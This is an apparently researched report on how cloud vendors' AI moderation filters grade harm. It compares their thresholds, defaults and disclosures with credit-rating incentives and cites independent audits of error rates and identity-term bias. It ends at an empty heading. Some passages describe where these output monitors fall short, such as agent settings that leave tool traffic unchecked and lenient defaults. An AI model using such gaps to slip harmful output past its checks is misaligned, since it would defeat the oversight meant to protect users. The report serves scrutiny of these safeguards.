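# Outsourced AI safety ratings and the incentives of the firms that issue them

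## Safety grades bought from outside: who issues them, who pays and who relies on them

An outsourced safety rating is a judgment of risk that one company buys from another. A firm that runs a chatbot, for example, can send each reply to an outside service, which returns a risk grade such as "low" or "high". The firm then acts on the grade, usually without seeing how the service reached it. Other raters grade whole AI models or certify the companies behind them. The market for credit ratings, which grade the risk that a borrower will not repay, has worked similarly for more than a century.

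In a hypothetical case, a student complains about a classmate to a homework chatbot for teenagers, and the chatbot drafts a reply that makes fun of the classmate. Before showing the reply, the company that runs the chatbot sends it to a moderation vendor, an outside firm that classifies text, images or model output by risk of harm. The vendor rates the reply "medium", and the company has to decide whether to show it to the student.

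The grade does not settle whether a company should show a reply. *Confidence scores and severity levels*, training material from the vendor Stream, places targeted ridicule at "medium", the second of four levels, and describes that level as clearer violations that "may still need review". A moderator can review a forum post an hour later, but a company cannot hold a live chat reply that long, so it has to show the reply or drop it.

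Some vendors go further and recommend an action. The response from Moderation API (2025), a smaller firm, includes a recommendation to reject, review or allow the content. The firm also sells a single severity score, and its *Severity score for content* (2025) gives the example of blocking content above 90% and reviewing content above 50%. Those numbers are cut-offs, the scores where one grade ends and the next begins, so texts that score 51 and 89 both go to review. The firm calls its score "opinionated". The score ranks illicit content above hate, and hate above swearing, so a customer who buys it also gets that ranking of harms.

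Several parties have a stake in a grade of "medium". The vendor issues it. The homework company is the deployer, which puts the system before users and is responsible for what the system does. A third company may have built the model that produced the text. Users bear the harm if the grade is wrong, and so may the classmate, who never opened the app. A regulator may later ask whether the deployer took reasonable care, and vendors tend to leave that question to the deployer. Google Cloud's *Moderate text*, the documentation for one such service, invites customers to define their own thresholds and disclaims responsibility for business decisions based on the scores.

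### Two kinds of error

*Watching the Watchers* (Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, 2024) measured how often four commercial services graded harmless content as harmful (false positives) and harmful content as harmless (false negatives). On 50,000 short texts drawn from the MegaSpeech collection, half of them toxic, Google's service flagged 41.3% of the harmless texts and missed 12.0% of the toxic ones. OpenAI's flagged 8.4% and missed 37.3%.

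A deployer has a financial reason to prefer OpenAI's service to Google's. If the 2024 rates held for a forum that receives a million messages, one in a hundred of them toxic, Google's service would wrongly flag about 409,000 messages and miss 1,200 toxic ones. OpenAI's would wrongly flag about 83,000 and miss 3,730. Wrong flags immediately cost the deployer money in review staff and annoyed customers, and they also hurt the people whose harmless messages are removed. Missed toxic messages hurt the people who read them, but affect the deployer only if someone complains or sues.

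Leniency in this sense is a choice about which error to tolerate, and a deployer may have good reasons for it. Rating inflation, by contrast, means grades that are systematically more favourable than the true risk warrants.

### One reply, one model, one company

The "medium" in the example covers a single item. If it is wrong, the error affects one reply, and anyone who doubts the grade can read that reply. A grade for a whole model summarizes the results of many test prompts in a word or a number, and any error in it affects every deployer that chose the model because of that grade. A certificate covers a company. An assessor attests that the company follows certain practices, such as those on privacy or security. Customers can rarely check these practices by looking at the product, so they may not learn that a certificate was worthless until after a breach.

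Credit raters make a similar distinction. S&P Global Ratings' *Guide to Credit Rating Essentials* (2024) explains that an agency can rate a borrower as a whole or one of its debts, and that it usually evaluates the borrower first.

### Credit ratings in brief

A bond is a loan that a company or government takes from investors instead of a bank. The borrower, called the issuer, promises to pay interest and return the principal. If it fails to pay in full and on time, it defaults. A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how able and willing the issuer is to keep that promise.

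S&P, one of the three large credit rating agencies alongside Moody's and Fitch, grades from AAA at the top through AA, A, BBB, BB, B, CCC, CC and C to D, which means default. Plus and minus signs divide the grades from AA to CCC, and each step, such as from A to A-, is called a notch. Regulators and investors generally treat BBB- and above as investment grade and anything lower as speculative grade.

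Agencies also rate securities that banks build from pools of loans, such as mortgages. The bank divides the pool into tranches, slices that take losses in a set order. The last tranche to take losses can get a AAA rating even when the underlying loans are of ordinary quality.

A scale of letter grades is ordinal, meaning that it gives the order of its steps but not the distance between them. S&P Global Ratings (2009) states in its criteria that its ratings mainly provide relative rankings and do not measure absolute default probability. Calibration is a stricter standard that requires the stated probability of an outcome to match how often it occurs. If a calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on a hundred days, it should rain on about ten of them. An agency that states no probability cannot be tested this way. Later defaults still show how often borrowers with each grade failed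 to repay, which is the main reason for using the credit market as evidence about raters in general.

### What later defaults reveal

S&P Global Ratings' *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025) sets the agency's corporate ratings against 44 years of defaults. The averages for 1981 to 2024 look like this:

| Rating at the start of the year | Issuers that defaulted within the year |
|---|---|
| AAA | 0.00% |
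| AA | 0.02% |
| A | 0.05% |
| BBB | 0.14% |
| BB | 0.56% |
| B | 2.93% |
| CCC to C | 26.12% |

Default risk rises with each step down in credit rating, but some steps add much more than others. The increase is 0.03 percentage points from AA to A and 23 points from B to the bottom group. The default rate for the same rating also varies from year to year. Among issuers rated B, 13.84% defaulted in 1991 and 0.25% in 2007.

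The same letter has also meant different things for different products. S&P Global puts the five-year default rate at 0.34% for companies rated AAA and at 3.49% for AAA securities built from pooled assets, about ten times as high. These figures include the collapse of highly rated mortgage securities in 2007 and 2008. Yet S&P states in its criteria that it intends its symbols to indicate the same general level of creditworthiness across sectors and over time. Measuring the gap required a long record of grades and outcomes.

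The record has weak spots, because S&P counts the defaults itself and uses some judgment in deciding what qualifies. Nearly 60% of the defaults it counted in 2024 were distressed exchanges, in which a struggling borrower gives its lenders something worth materially less than it had promised. But outsiders can redo much of the work. Rating agencies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises them, must disclose standardised performance statistics, rating histories and a clear definition of every symbol, according to SEC staff (SEC, 2025). Smaller agencies also publish comparisons of their ratings with later defaults. KBRA (2026) found that, over ten years, issuers and securities it had rated below investment grade defaulted at nearly 18 times the rate of those it had rated investment grade.

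A credit default has a date, and somebody loses money on it. Moderation failures leave no comparable record. When a chatbot shows a student a cruel reply that a vendor graded "low", the student may simply close the app, and nobody records the case. People who test moderation vendors therefore use texts that someone has already labelled as toxic or harmless, and treat the label as the outcome. Researchers can use the credit record to show how a way of paying raters has biased their grades. Whether it would bias moderation grades in the same way depends on who pays the vendor and what the payer wants.

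### Who pays the rater

John Moody began selling manuals of railroad bond ratings in 1909, and investors were the main source of income for credit rating agencies for the next sixty years. According to the Mercatus Center's *A Brief History of Credit Rating Agencies*, the industry switched to charging issuers in the early 1970s. SEC staff describe a conflict of interest in this issuer-pays arrangement, because an agency may rate more favourably than the facts warrant in order to keep the client. A lenient grade lets the issuer borrow at a lower interest rate, but investors bear the loss if the borrower defaults. An unduly harsh grade costs the issuer money. An AI developer that hires an evaluator to grade its model is in the same position as the bond issuer, as is a firm that pays for its own certificate.

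Issuers can also shop for ratings, obtaining or previewing several and using the most favourable. An agency that knows its clients do this has a reason to soften its ratings before a client asks.

Mandel (2020), in *Credit Rating Agencies*, a paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, defends the arrangement on the grounds that agencies paid by issuers can publish their ratings free of charge. Investors, journalists and academics scrutinise the ratings every day, and an agency that hopes to survive the next downturn has a reputation to protect. This is a fair argument about public ratings, but it is much weaker for private letter ratings, which the agency gives to the issuer or to particular investors but does not publish. The SEC staff believe that competitive pressure on raters is stronger for private letter ratings.

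Reputation also matters less when one client supplies much of an agency's income. An SEC rule bars an agency from issuing ratings requested by a client that provided 10% or more of the agency's net revenue in the previous year. Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the SEC refused a small agency, Egan-Jones, a temporary exemption from the rule. The dispute began when a client asked for an unusually large number of ratings.

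Moderation vendors mostly work under the older user-pays arrangement, in which the party that relies on the rating pays for it. That party has a reason to want an accurate rating, but the credit market suggests it may also have reasons to want a skewed one. Mandel argues that investors who pay for ratings want harsh grades when they buy a bond, because a low grade brings a higher yield, and slow downgrades once they own it, because their portfolios then look sounder to customers and regulators. An insurer may want a high grade from the start, since a better rating lowers the capital that regulators require it to hold. Both investors and insurers rely on the grades and also show them to others.

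A deployer can be in the same position. It uses the vendor's grade to decide what to show, and it may later cite the grade as proof of care. A lenient grade lowers its review costs and means fewer blocked replies, while its users bear most of the harm from unsafe replies that the grade misses. The pressure on the vendor to be lenient is probably weak as long as the grade stays inside the company, because a deployer that wants fewer blocked replies can raise its own cut-off instead. That changes if an outsider asks to see the vendor's grade, because a low risk grade from a supplier looks better than a cut-off the deployer raised itself. Regulatory reliance, a rule that attaches legal consequences to a private firm's rating, would make such requests routine. United States bank regulators first attached such consequences to bond ratings in 1936.

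A public or charitable body could pay instead. The best-known version in the credit debate is random assignment, in which a central organisation picks an agency from an approved list for each new bond and pays it a fixed rate. The issuer can no longer shop around for a high grade, and the rater gains nothing by pleasing it. Mandel objects that the rater gains nothing from careful work either, and might grade too harshly to avoid embarrassing downgrades later. Issuers would then pay higher interest, while investors would bear the losses from risks that careless raters missed. Mandel also expects that if the government keeps the list, raters will be pressed to go easy on government debt, so a public payer can want leniency too.

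His objection about effort rests partly on timing, since judging a credit rater takes a full cycle of boom and recession. The objection is weaker for grades on single items, because a public body could test a vendor on labelled texts at any time and drop it from the list if it did badly.

In the last pattern, which has no counterpart in bond ratings, some raters sell the product they rate. OpenAI offers its moderation service free, and a developer can ask for generated text and moderation scores in a single request, so the company grades its own model's reply as it delivers it. The big cloud companies also sell both language models and moderation. A lenient grade makes such a seller's model look safer and interrupts customers less often, while users bear the harms it misses. An overly strict grade makes the seller's product more annoying to use. But a scandal over a harmful reply would hurt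 the seller far more than it would hurt an independent vendor, and a free service has no fee to protect. Hartmann and colleagues tested services from four companies of this kind, but they did not compare how a company grades its own model's replies with how it grades a competitor's.

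## The harm grades sold by Microsoft, Google and Amazon

Microsoft, Google and Amazon all sell access to language models through their cloud businesses, and all three grade what those models write. Their services work in roughly the same way. A classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories, checks the user's prompt and the model's reply for several kinds of harm, such as hate or violence. The service turns the classifier's output into one of four grades for each kind of harm and blocks the text if a grade reaches the threshold the deployer has set. All three companies call the top grade "high", but they don't all mean the same thing by it.

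Suppose the homework chatbot calls the student's classmate stupid. This is clearly an insult, but a fairly mild one, so a service that grades the severity of harm should rate it "low", while a service that grades the probability that text is harmful should rate it "high". A veiled hint that the classmate should hurt himself could get the opposite ratings, because the harm could be severe but a classifier may assign a low probability to a meaning that is only implied.

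### Microsoft: how bad the harm would be

Azure AI Content Safety is Microsoft's moderation service. Deployers can send it text from any source, and Microsoft also builds its classifiers into the models it sells through Azure, its cloud platform. The classifiers look for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and assign each a severity level. Microsoft says this level is meant to indicate how serious the consequences of showing the content would be. Text is rated in whole numbers from 0 to 7. Deployers can ask for that number or for a shorter scale of 0, 2, 4 and 6, on which each value covers two of the original levels. For images, only the shorter scale is available.

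Microsoft publishes an example for every level. In the self-harm category, a sentence that mocks a group's suicides is at level 4, and one that tells a person to kill themselves is at level 5. Both become 4, or "medium", on Microsoft's shorter scale, so a deployer that blocks only "high" would let both through.

The filter built into Azure's models grades text as safe, low, medium or high. It checks both prompts and replies, blocks any that reach the threshold, and reports which category was responsible. Microsoft sets the default threshold at medium for all four harms. The default therefore lets through Microsoft's own example of low-severity hate, "I hate you! You are so stupid." The reply about the classmate might also pass, although Microsoft's definition of medium includes insults and bullying, and it is hard to say where a low-severity insult ends and bullying begins.

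Deployers can also set the wrong threshold. A threshold of "low" blocks the most text because it flags everything graded low or above, while "high" flags only the most severe content. Microsoft's documentation mistakenly describes "low" as "least restrictive" and "high" as "most restrictive". A company that relied on those descriptions to set up a chatbot for children would choose "high" and get the weakest filter available short of switching it off.

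### Google: how likely the text is to be harmful

Google offers its Gemini models through two routes, which use different grades. On the Gemini API, the route for individual developers, the service rates the probability that content is unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high, and blocks content based only on that probability, not its severity. Google's *Safety settings* illustrates the difference with two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first might be more likely to count as unsafe, but a reader might consider the second more severe. The deployer chooses between "block few", which blocks only text with a high probability of harm, "block some", which adds medium, and "block most", which adds low.

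Google's cloud customers get more information. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes two scores between 0 and 1 for each kind of harm, one for probability and one for severity, and the service converts each score into its own four-step grade. The default blocking method, called SEVERITY, uses both grades and blocks the text if either one reaches the threshold. Despite its name, it therefore blocks everything that a probability-only filter would block at the same threshold, and sometimes more. The settings page in the cloud console uses probability alone, so choosing to block medium and above there produces a different filter from the equivalent setting in code.

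Google publishes sample output with the scores left in, and this gives a rare view of how a vendor turns numbers into grades. These are some of the severity scores, in ascending order:

| Kind of harm | Severity score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.190 | Negligible |
| Harassment | 0.221 | Medium |
| Hate speech | 0.285 | Low |
| Harassment | 0.308 | Medium |
| Dangerous content | 0.434 | Medium |
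| Jailbreak (an attempt to get around a model's safety rules) | 0.770 | Medium |

The score 0.285 is graded "low" and 0.308 "medium", though they differ by only 0.023, while 0.434, more than five times as far from 0.308, is also "medium". A deployer that blocks text graded medium would block the second and third texts but not the first. Google says it rounds the scores to one decimal place, although the samples show many more digits. With rounding, 0.285 and 0.308 would both be 0.3, and the deployer could not see why their grades differed.

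The table also gives a harassment score of 0.221 a higher grade than a hate speech score of 0.285, so Google must use different cut-offs for different harms or have changed them between versions of the filter. The harassment scores alone are hard to explain with one version, because 0.190 is negligible and 0.221 is medium, so the whole "low" grade would have to fit into a gap of about 0.03. However, the samples are not a careful record. Identical scores appear beside code for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so Google seems to have copied at least one output from elsewhere, and an outsider cannot tell which version produced it.

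Most of the samples use the same prompt, in which the model has instructions to be as mean as possible and the user asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. At its strictest setting, the filter gave one reply a harassment probability of 0.716 and another 0.459, graded both medium and blocked them. It gave a third reply 0.0003 and graded it negligible. The filter grades the reply, and a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a deployer that tests a prompt once learns little about how often the filter will block the replies. The blocked replies may have been harmless, since Google defines harassment as abuse of another individual and the requested insults were aimed at the universe.

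### Amazon: how confident the classifier is

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells models through a platform called Bedrock. Its filter, Bedrock Guardrails, covers hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and attempts to manipulate the model. It grades the confidence that a text belongs in each category as none, low, medium or high. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that a statement graded "high" for hate is very likely to be hateful. This grade is close to Google's probability, which Google also calls a confidence score. Neither company says what percentage a grade stands for.

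At Amazon, the deployer then sets a filter strength. Low strength blocks only text graded "high", and high strength blocks everything graded "low" or above. "Low" is therefore Amazon's most permissive active setting, but it is Microsoft's strictest. A deployer that copied its settings word for word from one cloud to the other would reverse its policy.

In June 2026 AWS added a second interface for agents (programs in which a model plans tasks and uses tools over many steps). It returns a score for the deployer to act on and blocks nothing itself. AWS's *Safeguard your agentic AI applications with the Amazon Bedrock Guardrails InvokeGuardrailChecks API* lists the possible scores for harmful content as 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, and says they measure severity, "not the certainty of the underlying model". Amazon therefore sells both a confidence grade and a severity score for the same kinds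 of harm, and AWS does not explain how to convert one into the other.

The new score may not measure severity. AWS also describes it as showing how strongly the content matches the safeguard's criteria, and even a petty insult can match the definition of an insult perfectly. In one of AWS's examples, a message asking how to hack a bank scores 0.8 for misconduct and 0.6 for violence, although hacking a bank doesn't physically hurt anyone. AWS suggests that a financial company might block at 0.4, which would treat this request as violent content, while a creative writing tool might block only at 0.8.

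### What the vendors disclose

None of the three companies publishes the cut-offs between its classifier's grades. Microsoft comes closest, because it defines each of its eight levels and shows how it groups them into four. But it does not disclose how the classifier separates a 3 from a 4, the boundary between "low" and "medium". There may be no simple cut-off to disclose, since Microsoft describes its classifiers as choosing among several classes rather than placing text on a continuous scale.

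A deployer can sometimes get a finer result than the four grades. Microsoft's separate moderation service returns the numbers from 0 to 7 for text, but the filter built into its models returns only the four words, according to Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)*. Google Cloud returns both scores, and a deployer who collected enough of them could work out roughly where the cut-offs lie. AWS's *GuardrailContentFilter* shows that Amazon's standard filter returns a grade without a number, so customers who want a finer result would have to use the newer six-step score.

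Error rates for each grade would be more useful than cut-offs. A deployer deciding whether to block at "medium" needs to know how often text graded "medium" is harmless and how often text graded "low" is harmful. None of the three vendors publishes these figures. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* says there is "no universally applicable estimate of accuracy" because performance depends on the customer's use and data. It advises customers to label their own examples, perhaps starting with 50 per category, measure false positives and false negatives, and repeat the process. Fifty examples would give only a rough estimate, since a filter that got 5 of them wrong could plausibly have a true error rate anywhere from about 3% to 22%.

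Microsoft is right that accuracy varies between uses, as a filter that works well on forum posts may do badly on medical notes. But a vendor could still publish results on a named set of texts, and customers could then check how closely those texts resemble their own. Microsoft gives customers sample data for trying out the service, but no results on that data. It names only eight languages in which it has specifically trained and tested the text classifiers, and recommends that deployers do their own testing.

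Amazon advertises a number but describes it in two ways. On its product page, AWS says that Guardrails helps customers block up to 88% of harmful content in text and images. On its news blog, AWS says that the filter detects harmful content with up to 88% accuracy. The first figure is the share of harmful items that the filter catches, and the second would normally mean the share of all items that it classifies correctly. These can differ widely. If 1% of a site's images are harmful, a filter that blocks nothing is 99% accurate but catches no harmful images. "Up to" makes either claim hard to check, and neither includes a false positive rate.

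OpenAI discloses more about its free moderation service. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the classifier's AUPRC for each of 13 kinds of harm. AUPRC combines precision, the share of flagged texts that are really harmful, with recall, the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags, across all possible cut-offs. A perfect classifier scores 1. OpenAI's scores range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, and the company links to public test data. The results date from September 2024, and a deployer cannot use them to work out how many errors to expect at the cut-offs that OpenAI uses for its own flags. OpenAI does not publish those cut-offs, as a contributor to the developer forum thread *Understanding category_scores moderation values* pointed out.

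### What happens if the deployer changes nothing

Many deployers will never change the settings, so the defaults matter a lot. Microsoft's filter is on by default and set to medium. For the models Microsoft sells directly, only customers it has approved may switch the filter off. At one point Microsoft accepted applications for full control only from "managed customers", and said it was not possible to become one.

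The protection is weaker for agents. Microsoft says an agent's settings completely replace those of the model inside it. In its example, a deployer sets the model to check for violence but sets the agent to check only the user's question and the final answer. Nothing then checks for violence in what the agent sends to its tools or what the tools send back.

Google's adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and every later model. Google still blocks some content, such as child sexual abuse material, whatever settings the deployer chooses. On the cloud platform, "off" also means the service returns no scores, so a deployer that keeps the default has no grades to review if a user complains. Some of Google Cloud's instructions still list "block medium and above" as the default, so a deployer who read only those could wrongly think a filter was running.

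Amazon applies a guardrail only if the deployer creates one and attaches it to its requests. Turbot, which sells cloud management software, lists medium strength as the standard setting in Amazon's console for the five kinds of harmful content (*AWS > Bedrock > Guardrail > Settings*). At that strength, the guardrail would probably block an unmistakable insult about the classmate, because the classifier would classify it as an insult with high confidence. The same reply might pass Microsoft's default filter because the harm is mild, and it might pass Google's default settings because they don't grade the harm.

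### When the classifier changes

A threshold that suits one version of a classifier may be too strict or too lenient for the next, so a deployer that has tested its settings needs to know when the vendor changes the classifier. Ideally, the deployer can also choose when to switch.

Google Cloud says that it does not update the adjustable filter for a model it has already released, though it may do so for a future model. Deployers therefore get stable grades as long as they keep the same model, but when they upgrade, the model and its grader can change at the same time. If the new version produces fewer replies graded "high", the model may have become safer or the filter more lenient, and deployers cannot tell which from the grades alone. Google's separate text moderation service avoids this problem because callers can specify a version of its classifier, an option available since July 2024,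 according to Google Cloud's *Version history*.

Amazon offers its filter in two tiers. Classic keeps the existing behaviour and supports English, French and Spanish, while the newer Standard tier is more robust and supports more than 60 languages. Classic was the default when AWS introduced the tiers in 2025, according to its *Tailor responsible AI with new safeguard tiers in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* presents the choice as a way to control when to adopt changes, and sensibly recommends moving less critical systems first. It does not promise that the classifier within a tier will stay the same. The newer scoring interface has "no versions to manage" (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows*, 2026). This saves work, but deployers whose scores shift have no version numbers to compare.

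Of the three firms, Microsoft gives customers the least help in tracking changes to its filters. In *Updates to content filtering* (Donoher, 2025), a post on Microsoft's question site, a developer described software that used a model on Azure to turn incident reports into structured data. The reports described injuries, and the filter blocked the same prompt for suspected self-harm about 60% of the time. A few weeks later the prompt passed consistently, although he had not changed it, the model or the filter settings. He asked for a list of updates because he worried that another "stealth" change could bring the problem back. A volunteer moderator, who does not speak for Microsoft, replied that there was no public changelog and that Microsoft could adjust the classifiers without changing the interface version.

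This is one customer's account, and he did not say how many times he repeated the test. If he repeated it more than a few times, chance probably doesn't explain the result, since a prompt that fails 60% of the time would pass five times in a row only about once in a hundred. The change was an improvement for him, but a deployer whose filter had started to miss real threats of self-harm would have received no error messages.

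OpenAI is more open about how upgrades affect its scores. It plans to upgrade its classifier continuously and warns that policies based on the scores may need recalibration. It also offers the September 2024 version under a dated name for deployers who want to stay with the classifier they tested. OpenAI announced that version in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), saying that its scores now matched the probability of a violation more accurately and would be much more consistent across future models. If that holds, a cut-off of 0.7 should keep roughly the same meaning after an upgrade. Google, Amazon and Microsoft make no comparable promise about their grades.

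### Grading one's own product

A cloud company that grades its own models' replies has a reason to be lenient, because strict grades annoy its customers. It can make the grades more lenient by changing how it trains the classifier, where it puts the cut-offs or what default threshold it sets, but outsiders can see only the default threshold.

Google leaves its additional filters off by default "due to the model's inherent safety", so the model's replies go ungraded because the seller considers its own model safe. An innocent explanation is that newer models refuse most harmful requests themselves, so a filter would mainly add false positives like the complaint to the universe. Google could well be right, but testing the claim would require error rates with the filter on and off, which Google does not publish.

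Companies respond to the conflict differently. Microsoft has much the same interest as Google in not interrupting customers, yet it keeps its filter on and makes customers ask permission to remove it. Google's filters are free, but Amazon charges for each evaluation, as AWS's *GuardrailContentFilterConfig* indicates, so it loses revenue when a deployer switches the filter off. The fee gives Amazon a reason to want deployers to use the filter, but not a reason to make the grades strict.

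The usual reply is that a scandal would cost the seller more than it gains from leniency, since deployers could move to another cloud. AWS calls its protections "industry-leading", so safety is part of what it sells. Microsoft and Amazon also grade output from models they do not sell. Amazon's filter works with models hosted elsewhere. InfoQ's *Azure API Management Ships Unified Model API and MCP Content Safety* (2026) reports that Microsoft extended its gateway, which can apply content safety checks to model traffic, to models from Anthropic and Google. A customer could check whether either company favours its own models by submitting similar replies from several models and comparing the grades.

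This is a good argument against crude favouritism, and no public evidence shows that any of the three companies rates its own models more kindly. It is weaker against general leniency, which would benefit every model the service grades. Harm also threatens a vendor's reputation only if someone traces it back to the filter. Even when a harmful reply becomes public, the vendor can point out that the deployer chose the threshold and was supposed to test it.

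Customer complaints may also make the grades more lenient without anyone intending it. Microsoft says in *How Azure AI Content Safety helps protect users* that it will keep improving the service through research and customer feedback. Developers notice false positives immediately because their software returns an error, and Microsoft advises those who keep getting them to ask its support staff to review the classification. A harmful reply that the filter misses produces no error, so developers are less likely to report it.

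## Independent tests of moderation services

The cloud vendors publish no error rates for their grades, so outsiders have to measure them by running labelled texts through the services. They can do this without the vendors' cooperation, but they see only what a customer sees, and their results depend on the accuracy of the labels.

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent more than five million queries to five commercial services between March and August 2024. They tested OpenAI's moderation service, Google Cloud's text moderation, Amazon Comprehend, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator and Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores how toxic a comment is. Amazon and Microsoft build different products, Bedrock Guardrails and Azure AI Content Safety, into their model platforms, so the results may not apply to those.

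The researchers used four sets of English texts. Civil Comments contains 50,000 fairly long comments, and its abuse is mostly explicit. HateXplain contains 14,000 short posts, and its abuse is also explicit. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) has 33,000 texts, which often imply a stereotype without stating it. ToxiGen's 7,800 texts, some of them machine-written, demean groups without using slurs. Each service has its own categories of harm, so for each dataset the researchers picked the categories that fitted best and used the highest score among them.

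The table gives the share of harmless texts that each service flagged, followed by the share of hateful texts that it missed:

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% / 8.1% | 44.2% / 20.0% | 12.9% / 25.1% | 7.2% / 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 4.0% | 50.3% / 22.4% | 39.1% / 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% / 28.1% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 32.0% / 42.0% | 16.4% / 63.9% |
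| OpenAI | 17.1% / 25.6% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 9.0% / 53.4% | unclear |
| Perspective | 3.3% / 20.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% | 21.8% / 55.0% | 1.2% / 75.4% |

One result is unclear. The paper gives an accuracy of 70.3% for OpenAI on ToxiGen, but the error rates in the same row imply 80.6%.

Google's service over-flagged the most. It wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless texts in three of the four datasets, but it missed very little explicit abuse. On ToxiGen, Perspective flagged almost no harmless texts but missed three quarters of the hateful ones. Amazon's service performed best overall on Civil Comments and SBIC, but it missed about half of the hateful texts in ToxiGen.

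Some of these errors come from the cut-off rather than the classifier. The researchers also calculated each service's AUC, which is the chance that it scores a random hateful text above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. Perspective's accuracy on ToxiGen was only 62%, but its AUC was 83%. It usually scored hateful texts above harmless ones, but most hateful texts still fell below the cut-off. A deployer that knew this could lower the cut-off and catch many of them, but it would also get more false positives. Of the five vendors, only Jigsaw offered detailed advice on choosing a cut-off.

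Hartmann and colleagues' earlier audit, *Watching the Watchers* (2024), covered the same services except Perspective and used three of the same datasets. The error rates given at the start for Google and OpenAI come from its fourth dataset, MegaSpeech, on which Amazon missed 43.9% of the toxic texts and Microsoft missed 41.9%. The 2024 table lists Amazon's 92.2% on Civil Comments as "ROC AUC", but the 2025 table lists the same figure as accuracy and gives an AUC of 97.4%. A reader who compared the AUC columns would mistakenly conclude that Amazon's service had improved by five points.

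### Errors by targeted group

The averages hide large differences between the groups that the texts are about. For each group, the 2025 audit calculated an AUC on a mix in which half the texts concerned that group and half came from the dataset as a whole. These are the results on ToxiGen:

| Group | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 86% | 76% | 71% | 82% | 90% |
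| Asian people | 80% | 75% | 65% | 86% | 85% |
| Black people | 68% | 66% | 66% | 87% | 75% |
| Latinx people | 71% | 73% | 57% | 86% | 72% |
| Muslims | 75% | 50% | 61% | 85% | 86% |
| Jewish people | 77% | 49% | 64% | 86% | 81% |
| LGBTQIA+ people | 69% | 57% | 49% | 86% | 73% |
| People with disabilities | 80% | 41% | 68% | 93% | 82% |

For three of the eight groups, Google's scores were no better than chance at telling hateful text from harmless text. Google's service flagged 385 of the dataset's 400 texts about Jewish people. Only 200 of those texts were hateful, so it wrongly flagged at least 185. OpenAI's service was the most consistent across groups on this dataset. It was less consistent on Civil Comments, where its figure was 87% for texts about Latinx people and 72% for texts about LGBTQIA+ people.

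A group can also score badly because the dataset happens to contain harder texts about it. To rule this out, Hartmann and colleagues compared the scores of sentence pairs that differed only in the group named. They used 25,738 pairs built from templates and 9,190 built from real posts. Both sentences in a pair would score the same if the scores depended only on what was said about the group. Most minority terms raised the score, and terms for LGBTQIA+ people did so in every service. The word "gay" raised it by 0.24 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.05 for "LGBTQ+". Terms for Latinx people often scored lower than "White". Amazon's service was most sensitive to terms for Muslims and Jews, and OpenAI's was least sensitive overall.

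The likely cause is the training data. In HateXplain, 85% of the sentences containing one of the neutral identity terms were labeled hateful, and a classifier trained on such data can learn to treat the word itself as a sign of hate. It will then flag messages in which people describe themselves or respond to an insult, and miss attacks that never name their target. A student who tells the homework chatbot that he is gay may have his message blocked, while a classmate's veiled insult gets through.

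Two of the researchers also read about 2,000 of the errors on HateXplain and ToxiGen. Implied hate was among the most common reasons for a miss, accounting for 19% to 28% of the explanations they recorded, depending on the service. In another 7% to 12%, they decided that the text was not hateful and the dataset's label was wrong, so some of the errors counted in the tables are labeling mistakes.

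### Tests that see only the final decision

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used another benchmark, *POLY-GUARD*, to test 19 guardrails, including products that Microsoft and Amazon now sell alongside their language models. Guardrails are filters that check what goes into and comes out of a model. They collected more than 150 policy documents from eight fields, such as social media, finance and education, and extracted over 1,000 rules. They had language models with weak or no safety training write texts that broke each rule, and produced harmless counterparts on the same subject. The full set has over 100,000 texts.

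Tests like this often report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), as OpenAI does for its own classifier. AUPRC requires a score for each text, but Kang and colleagues say that Azure AI Content Safety and Bedrock Guardrails expose no explicit score for how likely a text is to be unsafe. Azure's severity levels don't measure this likelihood. For open models, the researchers could have estimated a probability from the model's output, but they found no clear evidence that such estimates were calibrated. They therefore recorded only whether each guardrail flagged the text.

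This is the share of rule-breaking texts that four of the guardrails caught:

| Guardrail | Messaging platforms | Education | Finance | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Content Safety | 12.7% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| OpenAI's current moderation model | 14.7% | 3.7% | 9.1% | 46.9% |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 27.9% | 43.9% | 53.0% | 79.7% |
| Granite Guardian (3B), an open model from IBM | 81.6% | 84.4% | 86.0% | 90.0% |

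Azure's zero in finance is understandable because the finance texts concern matters such as fraud and insider trading, which fall outside the filter's four categories of harm. The low figure for messaging platforms is harder to excuse, though platform rules also go beyond those categories. A homework company that bought one of these filters to enforce its own school rules could still learn from the education column that two of the filters would miss nearly every violation of the kind tested.

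Yes-or-no results can't show whether a classifier is weak or its cut-off is lenient. Perspective's results on ToxiGen looked very poor until the AUC showed that its ranking was fairly good, but these figures don't allow the same check for Azure or Bedrock. Kang and colleagues also found that guardrails often lean towards missing harmful text rather than flagging harmless text. A vendor that wanted to avoid annoying customers would choose that bias, but gaps in coverage would produce the same pattern. Two of the paper's authors list Virtue AI, a company, as an affiliation.

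### How far the services disagree

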